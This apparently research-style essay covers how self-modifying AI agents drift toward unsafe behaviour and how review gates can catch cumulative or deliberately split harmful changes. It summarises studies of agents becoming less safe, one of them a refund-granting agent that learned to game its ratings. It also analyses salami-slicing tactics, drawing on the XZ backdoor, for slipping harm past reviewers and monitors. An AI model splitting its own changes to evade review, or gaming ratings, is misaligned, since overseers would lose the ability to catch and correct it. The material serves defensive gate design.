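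Feng and colleagues designed policies to limit bad approvals, but even these could not do so indefinitely without a large loss in average performance. The researchers suggested that human experts could do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, while an automated policy handled the updates in between. A self-modifying system can accept as many updates in a day as a medical device receives in years, so the timing of its full reviews should probably depend on how much it has changed as well as how much time has passed.

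### The chain behind a hip implant

US regulators have for decades judged medical devices by comparing them with earlier ones. Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through a process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The predicate may itself have entered the market by comparison with an older device.

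According to Pain News Network's *Lax FDA Oversight of Medical Devices Exposed in Lawsuits*, the FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year through the 510(k) process and approves about 30 through a stricter route. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, found that the 510(k) process was not designed to judge whether a device is safe and effective, and recommended moving away from it.

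*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain. It follows the predicates of the ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup, back through 95 devices and more than five decades. FDA had cleared the implant without requiring a clinical trial. The manufacturer, DePuy, recalled it in 2010 after an unusually large number of patients needed surgery to replace it.

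The case shows that a regulator can approve each link in a chain without anyone testing whether the latest device is as safe as the earliest. It can't show how often long chains produce dangerous devices, since this was a single device, chosen because it had failed. The chain was also more complicated than a series of small steps, because a device can claim equivalence to several predicates and combine their features.

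A different rule applies when a manufacturer changes a device that FDA has already cleared. FDA's 2019 *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* summarised when a software change may need a new submission, for example if it introduces a new risk of significant harm, changes the measures that prevent such harm, or significantly affects the device's clinical performance.

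Under FDA's guidance, a manufacturer deciding whether a change needs a new submission should compare the changed device with the version the agency last cleared, and consider the cumulative effect of all changes since then. Four changes that each seem too minor to report may together require a new submission. This is a better rule than comparing each change with the one before. But once FDA clears a new version, that version becomes the reference, so the rule limits drift between reviews more than drift that builds up over several reviews.

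### Change control plans for AI devices

These rules suited software that stayed the same between reviews. For software that keeps learning, the FDA proposed in 2019 that a manufacturer describe the changes it expected to make and how it would test them. Once the agency had approved both, the manufacturer could make those changes without asking again.

This idea became the predetermined change control plan. FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 (McDermott+, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*) and released the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. A plan lets a manufacturer make the covered changes without a new application for each, though some modifications still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

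A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The assessment should compare each changed version with the device as it was before any of the changes. It should also consider how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect would be. The manufacturer therefore has to consider the combined effect before making the first change.

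US law also prevents one form of bio-creep. A company that uses a device with such a plan as a predicate must compare its new product with the version FDA originally authorised, not with one changed later under the plan. A series of automatic updates therefore can't lower the standard for the next device.

Under the guidance, manufacturers propose their own tests and pass marks, and FDA decides whether they are good enough. The guidance doesn't impose a single statistical rule like those Feng and colleagues tested. The agency has worked with Feng on better methods since December 2020. FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* describes research on how to approve updates when a model's performance decays over time and how to test many updates on the same data.

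FDA is still working out how to regulate newer kinds of AI. In August 2026, it asked for comments on devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027. An international group of regulators has published guidance on change control plans for software. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* describes this guidance as an attempt to harmonise the rules between countries.

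An AI laboratory could write a similar plan for a self-modifying system, but the plan would be harder to specify. A device manufacturer can usually say in advance that it will retrain a model on more scans or support another brand of scanner, whereas a self-modifying system may propose changes that nobody had thought of. The plan would have to list permitted kinds of change, such as adjustments to how an agent retries a failed tool, and require a full review of everything else. Feng and colleagues note that manufacturers have an incentive to make such lists as broad as regulators will allow. A laboratory that writes its own list has the same incentive, and it faces less restraint unless someone outside the company must approve the list.

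## Gradual loss of safety in AI systems that improve themselves

Feng and colleagues showed in simulations that a series of acceptable updates can make medical software worse. Experiments on real AI agents have since found that they often become less safe as they learn from their own work, even when their tasks are harmless. It is less clear how often this loss builds up over many small changes. Testing an agent only before and after it learns can't distinguish a gradual decline from one bad step, so the most useful experiments test it repeatedly along the way.

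### The misevolution study

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for self-modification with unintended harmful effects. The researchers looked for it in four parts of an agent: its model's weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows to complete a task).

The researchers studied weights using systems that train on tasks they generate themselves. In one of these, Absolute-Zero, a model invents programming problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results. The researchers compared models before and after self-training on standard sets of harmful requests, including the 400 in a test called HarmBench. Every model that had trained on its own data became less safe. Self-training lowered one 7-billion-weight model's rate of safe responses by more than three percentage points, to 59.5%. Extra safety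 training raised the rate to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

The best evidence of drift comes from a longer run, in which Shao and colleagues self-trained two models for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every 10 steps. Safety trended downwards as training went on, which they interpret as gradual, cumulative erosion. Their published trend lines are smoothed, so they could hide sudden drops. Even so, a gate that compared each version only with the one before would be unlikely to stop a decline like this. If safety fell steadily by ten percentage points over the 200 steps, for example, each 10-step interval would add only two unsafe responses out of 400.

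Most of the other results came from a single step or don't show how the loss built up:

| What changed | Result | Gradual or sudden? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: 200 steps of self-training | Safe responses declined | Gradual |
| Memory: three rounds of lessons from programming tasks | Refusals of malicious coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% | Unknown, tested before and after |
| Memory: 100 rounds of simulated customer service | Safety collapsed at round 60 | Sudden |
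| Tools: one new tool, reused once | 65.5% of cases unsafe, averaged over eight models | One step |
| Workflow: 20 rounds of redesign | Refusals of malicious coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% | Unknown, tested before and after |

The customer service agent's safety was stable until some time between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Each test had only ten questions, too few to detect a slow decline before the collapse.

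In the tool experiment, an agent wrote a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, and then met a similar job where security mattered. In 34.5% of cases the tool was insecure, and a reviewer could have found the flaw when the agent first proposed the tool. In another 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks, so inspecting the tool would not have revealed the problem.

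The redesigned workflow, which also looked harmless, made three independent attempts at a task and then chose among them. The final step tended to select the more detailed answer, which for a malicious request could be more harmful code.

Reviewing small increments is more likely to prevent the refund rule or an insecure tool than the 200-step decline, because each of the first two involves a single increment that a reviewer could refuse.

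### Harmless memories that make an agent less safe

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, studied how agents' safety changed as they built up memories from harmless tasks alone, with the models' weights fixed. After each task, the agent stored a short lesson, and at each later step it retrieved the three most relevant lessons. The researchers then gave it harmful tasks and measured how often it carried them out.

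They also tested agents whose memories came from a fixed set of earlier tasks, collected in advance. As a control, they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. These are the averages for the five models that went through every condition:

| | Harmful web tasks carried out | Harmful household tasks carried out |
|---|---|---|
| No memories | 41.2% | 23.3% |
| Memories collected in advance | 52.8% | 30.8% |
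| Memories built up during use | 53.4% | 29.9% |
| Extra instructions of the same length | 42.6% | 22.7% |

The control shows that the content of the memories caused the change, not the longer prompt. Each memory was harmless on its own, but most described how to get something done. Instructions for lighting a stove, for example, are useful for cooking but dangerous in other situations. The agent behaved unsafely more often when it could retrieve more memories at a time.

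In household tests every 20 steps, all seven models became less safe early on and then levelled off without recovering. They may have levelled off because the agent reads only three memories at a time, so once it has three relevant lessons, storing more only changes which ones it reads. However, Zhao and colleagues report that safety kept declining in longer runs of up to 800 steps.

Some of the apparent loss of safety was a gain in competence. In 18% to 39% of the household failures that the researchers examined, depending on the model, the memories had mainly helped the agent avoid formatting errors that had previously stopped it from carrying out the harmful task. A gate still needs to catch this change, but the change doesn't mean that the agent had become more willing to do harm.

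Adding memories of refusals to harmful requests limited the decline, but the agent then refused more harmless tasks as well.

### How common is drift without an attacker?

These experiments show that drift can happen without an attacker. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers published in October, that research has not established how common such drift is. Much of the evidence comes from attacks, where someone plants bad data on purpose. Chen, Feng and colleagues do accept that experience from harmless tasks can reduce safety in the settings researchers have tested.

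*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) compared personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools with otherwise identical assistants that could not. With no attacker involved, the self-modifying assistants failed 43.9% of 720 safety tests, and the others failed none. But the researchers had searched for cases where only the self-modifying assistant failed, revising the tasks up to five times to find them. The figures therefore show that such failures exist but are little guide to how common they are.

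Across all the tasks tried during the search, the self-modifying assistants failed 32% of the time and the others 24%. This is a fairer comparison, though the search still favoured tasks likely to expose self-modification. Das and colleagues also tested safety only at the end of a series of updates, so their results can't show whether the harm accumulated.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training, doesn't by itself establish that a system is drifting across updates. They argue that identifying cumulative harm requires testing the intermediate versions.

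Chen and colleagues propose a test that would measure drift more directly:

1. Give the agent ordinary successes, failures, refusals and corrections to learn from, with nothing planted by an attacker.
2. Keep the same safety questions, or probes, and the same rules about what the agent may do while it changes.
3. Record every candidate change, including those that the agent or its gate rejected, and the version of the scoring rule that judged it.
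4. Compare the agent's decisions on the probes with those of the original version.

They call the last quantity boundary drift:

$$BD_t = d(\mathbf{b}(A_0), \mathbf{b}(A_t))$$

Here $A_0$ is the original agent, $A_t$ is the agent after $t$ steps, $\mathbf{b}$ is an agent's list of decisions on the probes, and $d$ is a measure of difference chosen in advance. If $d$ is the share of decisions that changed, an agent that changes its decision on 10 of 200 probes has a boundary drift of 5%. This number doesn't show whether the agent became more or less safe, so researchers also have to check which decisions changed.

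Records of rejected changes help developers find the cause of a loss of safety. Suppose half of an agent's proposed changes skip asking the user for confirmation. If half of the accepted changes also skip it, the selection process has not added to the problem. If nine in ten do, the scoring rule is favouring unsafe changes, and the developers should fix it.

Zhao and colleagues' experiment used harmless tasks and fixed safety tests, so it is good evidence that drift occurs without an attacker. But it covered only seven models on a few benchmarks, too few to measure how common drift is among agents in ordinary use.

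### The "Devil's Moltbook" argument

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that a society of AI agents can't combine continual self-evolution, complete isolation from human correction, and safety that never declines. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents.

Their argument represents human safety standards as a probability distribution $\pi^*$, which gives nearly all its weight to safe outputs. The system's own outputs in round $t$ have the distribution $P_t$. The distance between the two is

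$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \| P_t) = \sum_z \pi^*(z) \log \frac{\pi^*(z)}{P_t(z)}$$

where $z$ is a possible output. This grows when the system becomes unlikely to produce outputs that the standard favours.

Isolation means that each new version depends only on the version before it, with no fresh information about $\pi^*$. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

$$I(\pi^*; \Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*; \Theta_t)$$

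where $\Theta_t$ is the state of the system and $I$ measures how much that state reveals about the safety standard. An isolated system therefore can't regain information it has lost. But the two sides can be equal, so the theorem doesn't prove that the system loses anything.

The rest of the argument depends on sampling. In each round, the system trains on $N$ of its own outputs. A kind of output with probability $p$ is missing from the sample with probability $(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in 1,000 and $N$ is 1,000, it is missing in about 37% of rounds. Wang and colleagues assume that when a behaviour and everything similar to it are missing from the training data, the behaviour becomes rarer on average. A correct refusal of some unusual dangerous request could gradually disappear this way.

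That assumption is plausible, but the paper doesn't prove it. The distance also grows if a system keeps answering safely but in fewer ways, so a larger distance doesn't always mean more harm. Although the abstract calls the combination impossible, the formal result is only that isolated self-evolution "typically" degrades safety. Chen and colleagues treat it as "a design constraint rather than a universal empirical law".

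Wang and colleagues also ran two self-evolving systems built on the small model Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. One system updated its weights, and the average harmfulness of its responses to attempts to bypass its safety training rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. In the other, which changed only its memory, harmfulness rose more slowly but truthfulness fell faster. These results fit the theory, though two systems based on one model can't show that decline is inevitable. The paper's examples from Moltbook, including agents that elaborated a made-up religion called Crustafarianism, are weaker evidence because they have no comparison group.

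The argument requires the system to be isolated. A review gate can end that isolation, but only if it brings in outside information, which can come from people or from a fixed test that people wrote. A system that reviews itself could still drift, because the theory allows a system to filter its training data using its own current state. One of the paper's suggested remedies is to compare the system with the original model every few rounds and partly reset it if it has moved too far.

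### Would smaller steps have prevented the decline?

None of these experiments compared small steps with large ones that added up to the same total change. The closest comparison comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that agents with memories collected in advance became about as unsafe as agents that built up memories one task at a time. The two groups used different memory systems and may not have stored the same amount, so this only weakly suggests that gradual change offers no protection by itself.

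We should also expect that result because if a gate accepts all 60 memories, the agent ends up with the same memories whether they arrived together or separately. Small steps can help only if the gate rejects some of them. When each memory is harmless, a reviewer who reads them one at a time has no reason to reject any. A safety test on the whole batch could reveal the problem, because the combined effect is much larger than that of one memory.

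One large review could therefore work better than 60 small ones for this kind of drift. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking safety across an agent's generations to catch changes that stay below the threshold in each generation but add up to serious harm.

A gate that tests updates for safety can still miss some gradual loss of safety. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes a gate for updates to personal assistants. It compares the risk in the worst category, checks that the assistant remains useful, and blocks updates that cause severe failures. The paper acknowledges that risk can rise in the other categories. For example, if the worst category has a failure rate of 10%, the rate in another could rise from 2% to 9% without affecting the comparison.

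A direct experiment would give several copies of an agent the same 60 candidate memories, in one batch, in six batches of ten, or one at a time. All copies would go through the same safety gate. The researchers would run the experiment twice, with the gate comparing each new version with the one it would replace in the first run and with the original in the second. They would also need to measure how much useful learning the gate rejected in each run, since a gate that rejected every memory would also prevent drift.

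## Harmful changes split on purpose

Drift requires no bad intent, but Premise 4 faces a harder test when whoever writes the increments wants a harmful change accepted, knows what the review gate checks and can choose how to divide the work. This could be a person who controls a self-modifying system, an outsider who feeds it bad material, or a system that has acquired a harmful aim. Human contributors made some of the best-documented attempts in open-source software, where anyone can read the code and propose changes.

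### What salami slicing covers

This tactic is often called salami slicing. Most accounts credit the phrase to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, who used it to describe how his party removed its rivals from power in the 1940s. People now use it for three tactics that call for different defences.

The simplest way to split a harmful change is into many small harms, each too minor for anyone to pursue. In 1998, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged four men with fitting petrol pumps with chips that slightly overstated how much petrol drivers had bought. Drivers noticed because the pumps charged them for more petrol than their tanks could hold. A self-modifying system could similarly make a series of edits, each leaving it a little less likely to ask permission. Every edit does some damage, so comparing the latest version with a much older one should reveal the total, just as it does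 for unintended drift.

An author can also divide one harm into parts that do no damage until they are all in place. In *Malicious commits to Linux kernel as part of university study* (2021), r00t4dm, a security engineer at the Chinese company Meituan, imagined someone contributing dozens of normal pieces of code over three months that together form a vulnerability an attacker can exploit. Comparing the program with an old version may reveal nothing until the last part arrives, because the program's behaviour may not change before then.

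The remaining tactic is to earn trust. The author does honest work until reviewers relax or hand over some of their authority, and then submits a harmful change, which may not be split at all.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is compression software used in many Linux systems. One person had been its main maintainer since 2009. In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending in small improvements. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reconstructs what happened next from the project's code history, emails and public records.

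Jia Tan's first proposal was a settings file for text editors. Competent code reviews and bug fixes followed, but most of the contributions were documentation and translations, which attract little scrutiny. In May and June 2022, other accounts, probably fake, pressured the maintainer to accept more help. By December, Jia Tan was publishing the project's releases and had set up its new home on the code-sharing site GitHub. Jia Tan wrote more than 500 patches (proposed changes) across several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025).

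Only eight of the changes to XZ Utils turned out to be malicious, all from early 2024. They added a backdoor that would have let the attackers into affected Linux servers without a valid password.

Anyone following the project would have seen an established maintainer adding test files and preparing a release. Part of the backdoor was in files that looked like ordinary test data. Another part was only in the release package Jia Tan built and never appeared in the public code history. Release packages normally differ slightly from that history, so a difference was no cause for alarm. A gate that reviews every diff has the same gap unless it also checks that the version people run is the one reviewers approved.

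Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because he noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian Linux were using too much processing time, not because he was reviewing XZ Utils. He had also seen errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a failed login took about 0.3 seconds before the backdoor was installed and 0.8 seconds afterwards.

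Freund found the backdoor in March 2024, less than five weeks after the first release that contained it. Most of the Linux versions that included it were still in testing, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it. They attribute the discovery partly to luck.

The XZ Utils attack relied mainly on earned trust, but the harm may also have been split across changes. The backdoor depended on a feature that another account had added in June 2023, supposedly to make the software faster. Przymus and Durieux could not establish whether that contribution was made in good faith.

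A limit on the size of changes would not have stopped Jia Tan. Reviewers were right to accept the early contributions, which were useful, but they should not have treated them as evidence that later changes would be safe. Meta's RADAR relies on the same inference when it requires a runbook to have a clean 60-day record. A clean record is good evidence against recurring accidents, but an attacker can keep one too, as Jia Tan did for more than two years.

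Przymus and Durieux warn that language models could make trust easier to earn by producing believable contributions with little effort. They suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that nobody builds a reputation on work they did not do. A self-modifying system's record has a further weakness, because the version that earned it may not be the one proposing the next change.

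Identifying the author doesn't solve this problem either. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a software security meeting thought it was important to know who developed the software they used. A laboratory already knows which system wrote an increment, but it still has to judge whether the increment is safe.

### The University of Minnesota patches

In 2020, two researchers at the University of Minnesota, Wu and Lu, tried to show that a small bug fix could introduce a security flaw into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) explain that they looked for places where the code already met all but one of the conditions for a vulnerability. They then wrote patches that fixed real minor bugs but also supplied the missing condition. Each patch changed fewer than five lines.

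They sent the patches to kernel developers in August 2020 under false identities. A reviewer would have seen a few lines from a stranger that appeared to fix a real bug.

The harmful change was split into parts, but the researchers had to write only the last one because earlier programmers had unknowingly contributed the rest. A reviewer who checked the same author's other submissions would therefore have found nothing suspicious. Wu and Lu also collected 138 earlier patches by other people that had introduced bugs, which shows that a fix can easily introduce one by accident.

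Accounts of how well the reviewers did are hard to reconcile. Wu and Lu describe waiting until a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, then pointing out the flaw and asking the maintainer not to use it. Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"* (2021) reports that the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board found that developers had caught or ignored every incorrect patch. According to the account quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, maintainers sometimes rejected patches for reasons other than the deliberate bugs. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four patches in the experiment, one of which was valid. The other three are too few to give a detection rate,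 especially if reviewers rejected some for unrelated reasons.

The researchers revealed the experiment themselves when they publicised their paper in November 2020. The larger dispute began the following April, when the university sent more faulty patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, took them for another deliberate test and banned the university from contributing. Edge (2021) reports in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* that Kroah-Hartman prepared to undo 190 earlier changes and set aside another 68 for individual checks.

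The April patches were poor work, and it was reasonable to suspect deliberate harm, but the advisory board concluded that they appeared to have been sent in good faith.

Kernel developers then re-reviewed the university's earlier contributions. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the results:

| Result | Changes |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
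| Already fixed by later changes | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Made before the research group existed | 9 |
| Author asked for removal | 1 |
| **Total** | **435** |

More than 80 developers helped with the reviews and fixes, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*, and Kroah-Hartman eventually reverted 37 patches. The reviewers found no sabotage, but they found 39 faults that still needed fixing. The university says the experiment's patches were the only deliberately flawed ones it sent. If so, the 64 changes that were incorrect or had already needed fixing, about 15% of the total, were honest mistakes that had passed review.

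The affair also made some developers more suspicious of small changes. Edge quotes one, Guenter Roeck, who said he was now much less inclined to accept minor bug fixes from people he didn't know.

### When splitting pays

Three test patches can't show whether splitting generally works, but a simple calculation can show what it depends on. Suppose reviewers catch a harmful change half the time when they see it whole. The author cuts it into $n$ equal parts, and reviewers judge each part independently. The chance that every part passes is

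$$P_{\text{pass}} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{2n^a}\right)^n$$

where $a$ describes how quickly detection falls as changes get smaller. If $a = 1$, a part one-tenth the size is one-tenth as likely to be caught. If $a = 2$, detection falls with the square of size, and if $a = 1/2$, it falls with the square root.

| How detection falls | Chance of catching each of ten parts | All ten parts pass | All parts pass if cut into 100 |
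|---|---|---|---|
| With the square root of size | 15.8% | 18% | 0.6% |
| In proportion to size | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| With the square of size | 0.5% | 95% | 99.5% |

The whole change would have passed 50% of the time, so under the square-root rule the author does much better not to split it. If the chance of detection falls in proportion to size, splitting helps a little, because catching two parts is no more useful than catching one. But even very fine splitting can't raise the chance of passing above about 61%. The author can get close to certain success only if the chance of detection falls more than in proportion to size.

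Nobody has measured how quickly the benefit of small changes fades when reviewers face deliberate sabotage. The Cisco data showed more defects found per line in small changes, which at least doesn't suggest that reviewers overlook them. But those defects were mostly honest mistakes, each contained in a single change. If a harm exists only when several parts combine, one part may contain nothing wrong for even a careful reviewer to find. How much of the harm is visible in each part then matters more than the part's size.

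Unlike splitting, earned trust lowers the chance that reviewers catch a harmful change submitted whole. If they catch a stranger's harmful change half the time but a trusted colleague's only 10% of the time, the colleague succeeds 90% of the time without splitting anything.

Automated tests can also be vulnerable to splitting. Suppose a test compares each version with the one before, using fresh questions each time. Random variation in the scores follows a normal distribution, and the test wrongly flags 1% of harmless changes. If it catches a whole harmful change half the time, it will catch a part with one-tenth of the effect only about 1.8% of the time. If the change is split into ten such parts, all ten will pass about 83% of the time.

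The test can be made more sensitive by accepting more false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless changes and still caught the whole harmful change half the time, all ten parts would pass only 49% of the time, so splitting would no longer help the author. But false alarms increase with the number of reviews. If honest authors also split their work into tenths, 100 changes a day become 1,000, and false alarms rise from five a day to 50. That adds to the workload of reviewers who may already be struggling to keep up.

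All these figures assume that one rejection ends the attempt. If the author can revise a rejected part and try again, with a 5% chance of rejection each time, getting all ten parts accepted takes an average of only 10.5 submissions. When a gate rejects a part as suspicious, it therefore needs to examine related changes that it has already accepted. Loops like autoresearch discard a failed edit and move on without looking back at earlier ones.

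Research on AI programs that monitor other AI systems reports a similar weakness in monitors that judge each step separately.

### Judging related changes together

To deal with splitting, US banking law treats separate cash payments as parts of one transaction. Banks must report large cash deposits to the government, and the threshold is $10,000, according to Federal Criminal Defense Advocates' *31 U.S. Code § 5324*. A customer could avoid the report by dividing the money into smaller deposits, which lawyers call structuring. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids this when done "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements". The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw's *31 U.S.C. § 5324*.

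The law also covers some payments between individuals. In an example from The Federal Criminal Attorneys' *Title 31 U.S. Code 5324*, a man owes a friend $12,000 for building work. The friend asks for $4,000 in cash on each of three days so that he won't have to file a report. Both men could face charges, even though no single payment would need to be reported. In another example, a man divides his cash among three banks, and none of them can tell that the whole transaction should be reported, so catching it requires someone who can see all the parts together.

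A review gate can apply its limits to related changes taken together. If a company requires a second reviewer for any change over 400 lines, five 90-line changes to the same part of an agent's harness in one week should also require one.

The difficult part is deciding which changes are related. Grouping them by author would have missed the University of Minnesota patches, and an attacker can use several accounts or agents. Grouping changes by what they affect is safer. For example, a reviewer could look at every recent change to how a system handles passwords, whoever wrote it.

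Structuring is illegal only if the person meant to evade a report, because many people make small deposits for ordinary reasons. A shop might deposit $4,000 every evening. Programmers also have good reasons to submit many small changes. A reviewer may be unable to establish what a self-modifying system intended, but a gate can block a harmful combination of changes whether or not it was intended.

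### Reviewing the accumulated diff

The most thorough way to judge changes together is to review the accumulated diff, meaning every difference between the current version and the last one that someone reviewed as a whole. In the calculation where detection falls with the square of size, all ten parts pass their separate reviews 95% of the time. If a later review of the accumulated diff catches the reassembled change half the time, the chance that the change gets through both stages falls to 48%. Assuming the later review catches half is optimistic, because the ten parts may be scattered among hundreds of legitimate changes.

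If a system makes 40 changes a day of 50 lines each, the accumulated diff could reach 40,000 lines after 20 working days. At 300 lines an hour, reading it would take 133 hours. The ten reviewers in the earlier example, with two hours a day each, would need almost seven working days and could review nothing else in that time. The diff will be shorter if later edits replace earlier ones, but reviewers tend to give less attention to each part of a long diff. Sorting it by subject would help, because one person could then read all the changes to permissions and another all the changes to memory.

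Waiting longer between these reviews saves work but gives a harmful combination more time to operate. It also makes mistakes harder to undo. After the XZ Utils attack, the main maintainer had to check almost three years of Jia Tan's contributions. The project also removed some changes that had not been confirmed as malicious, including the feature from June 2023, because they made the software harder to maintain. Edge reports that other maintainers had to check even Kroah-Hartman's 190 "easy" reversions, because some of the original patches had fixed real problems.

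If one increment gives an agent access to private files and another removes that access a week later, neither change appears in the accumulated diff. Reviewers therefore need the history of individual steps as well. The accumulated diff also doesn't show parts of a flaw that were already in the reference version, as some were in the Minnesota experiment. To find such a flaw, a reviewer has to read the surrounding code or use tools that search it. Wu and Lu recommend developing tools to detect code that is one condition short of a vulnerability.

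For weights, reviewers have to compare how the old and new versions behave instead. Even simple measurements can help. A gate could record how long each version takes to do standard tasks, how much memory it uses and which outside services it contacts. Reviewers could then investigate any difference that the approved changes don't explain. Freund's investigation began with an unexplained delay of about half a second per login.

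## A fixed error budget for the whole sequence

Comparing each version with a well-chosen reference prevents drift only if the test results are correct. Any test with a limited number of questions is sometimes wrong, and a gate that runs hundreds of tests has hundreds of chances to accept a useless or harmful change by luck.

Statisticians often allow a test a 5% chance of passing a change that does nothing. Suppose a system proposes 40 such changes and the tests err independently. The chance of at least one false acceptance is

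$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87$$

A gate with a 5% error rate has a 99% chance of accepting at least one of 90 useless proposals. If all 700 edits in autoresearch's two-day run had been useless, the same gate would have accepted about 35 of them.

An error budget is a fixed limit on the chance of making at least one false acceptance over the whole sequence. To stay within this limit, the gate must require stronger evidence at each step than an ordinary 5% test does.

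### Keeping whatever scores higher

Many self-modifying agents keep any change that raises the score, which is a weaker rule than a 5% test. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on three small language models that solved school maths problems. A separate model proposed edits to each agent's system prompt, and the loop kept every edit that raised the score on the same 40 problems. No large improvement was available, but the loop still kept an average of 13 to 21 edits per run. On 120 new problems, between 72% and 100% of those edits did not help. The smallest model lost about five percentage points of accuracy.

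ZayxShawn's alternative treats each test as a series of bets. The old and new prompts answer the same problems, and the gate ignores any problem that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with an imaginary $1 and, on each remaining problem, bets half its money that the new prompt got it right. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The gate accepts the edit if the money ever reaches $20, which takes at least eight wins.

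If the new prompt is no better than the old one, each bet is fair at best, so the average total never rises above $1. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most one in 20, or 5%. This holds even if the gate checks the total after every problem and uses it to decide when to stop, so statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. An ordinary 5% test assumes that the results are checked only once, after a number of problems fixed in advance, and checking them repeatedly raises its error rate.

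With this gate, the agents kept fewer than one edit per run. But the 5% limit applies to each edit separately, so it doesn't cap the chance of an error over a long run. ZayxShawn tried a stricter variant that controlled errors across rounds but rejected it because it sometimes missed a large, real improvement.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, chose to limit the error over the whole run. Their design, revised in 2026, replaces the original Gödel machine's formal proof that a change will help with statistical evidence that it does. Each attempt to change the system goes through these steps:

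1. The system proposes changes and may screen them on development data.
2. The gate freezes the chosen candidate, the current version, the score and the test.
3. It gives the attempt a number, $k$, and reserves an error allowance, $\alpha_k$, before anyone sees the results.
4. It compares the candidate with the current version on fresh data, and accepts the candidate only if the test passes at that allowance.
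5. It records the outcome. Failed and interrupted attempts use up their allowances too, and restarting the program doesn't reset $k$.

One suitable allowance for a total budget of 5% is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}$$

| Attempt | Allowance | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.833% | 3.333% |
| 3 | 0.417% | 3.75% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.545% |
| 40 | 0.003% | 4.878% |

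The total stays below 5% because $1/[k(k+1)]$ equals $1/k - 1/(k+1)$. When we add the allowances, all but the first and last terms cancel, leaving $0.05 \times [1 - 1/(n+1)]$ after $n$ attempts.

The proof that this controls the whole run is short. Let $F_k$ be the event that the gate accepts a candidate at attempt $k$ that does not improve the score. Then

$$P(F_1 \text{ or } F_2 \text{ or } \dots) \le \sum_k P(F_k) \le \sum_k \alpha_k \le 0.05$$

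The first inequality is the union bound. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, even if the events influence one another. The bound is useful here because each accepted change affects what the system proposes next.

The proof also makes no assumption about how the system picks its candidates, so it covers a system that deliberately tries to pass the tests by chance. It requires each test to be valid given everything that has happened so far. If the system could choose a candidate after seeing the confirmation questions, the guarantee would fail.

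The probability that every accepted change raises the true score is therefore at least 95%. A series of correct acceptances can't lower the score, because "better than" is transitive, unlike "no worse than, within a margin". Feng and colleagues had earlier designed similar limits for medical software.

### What the budget achieved in experiments

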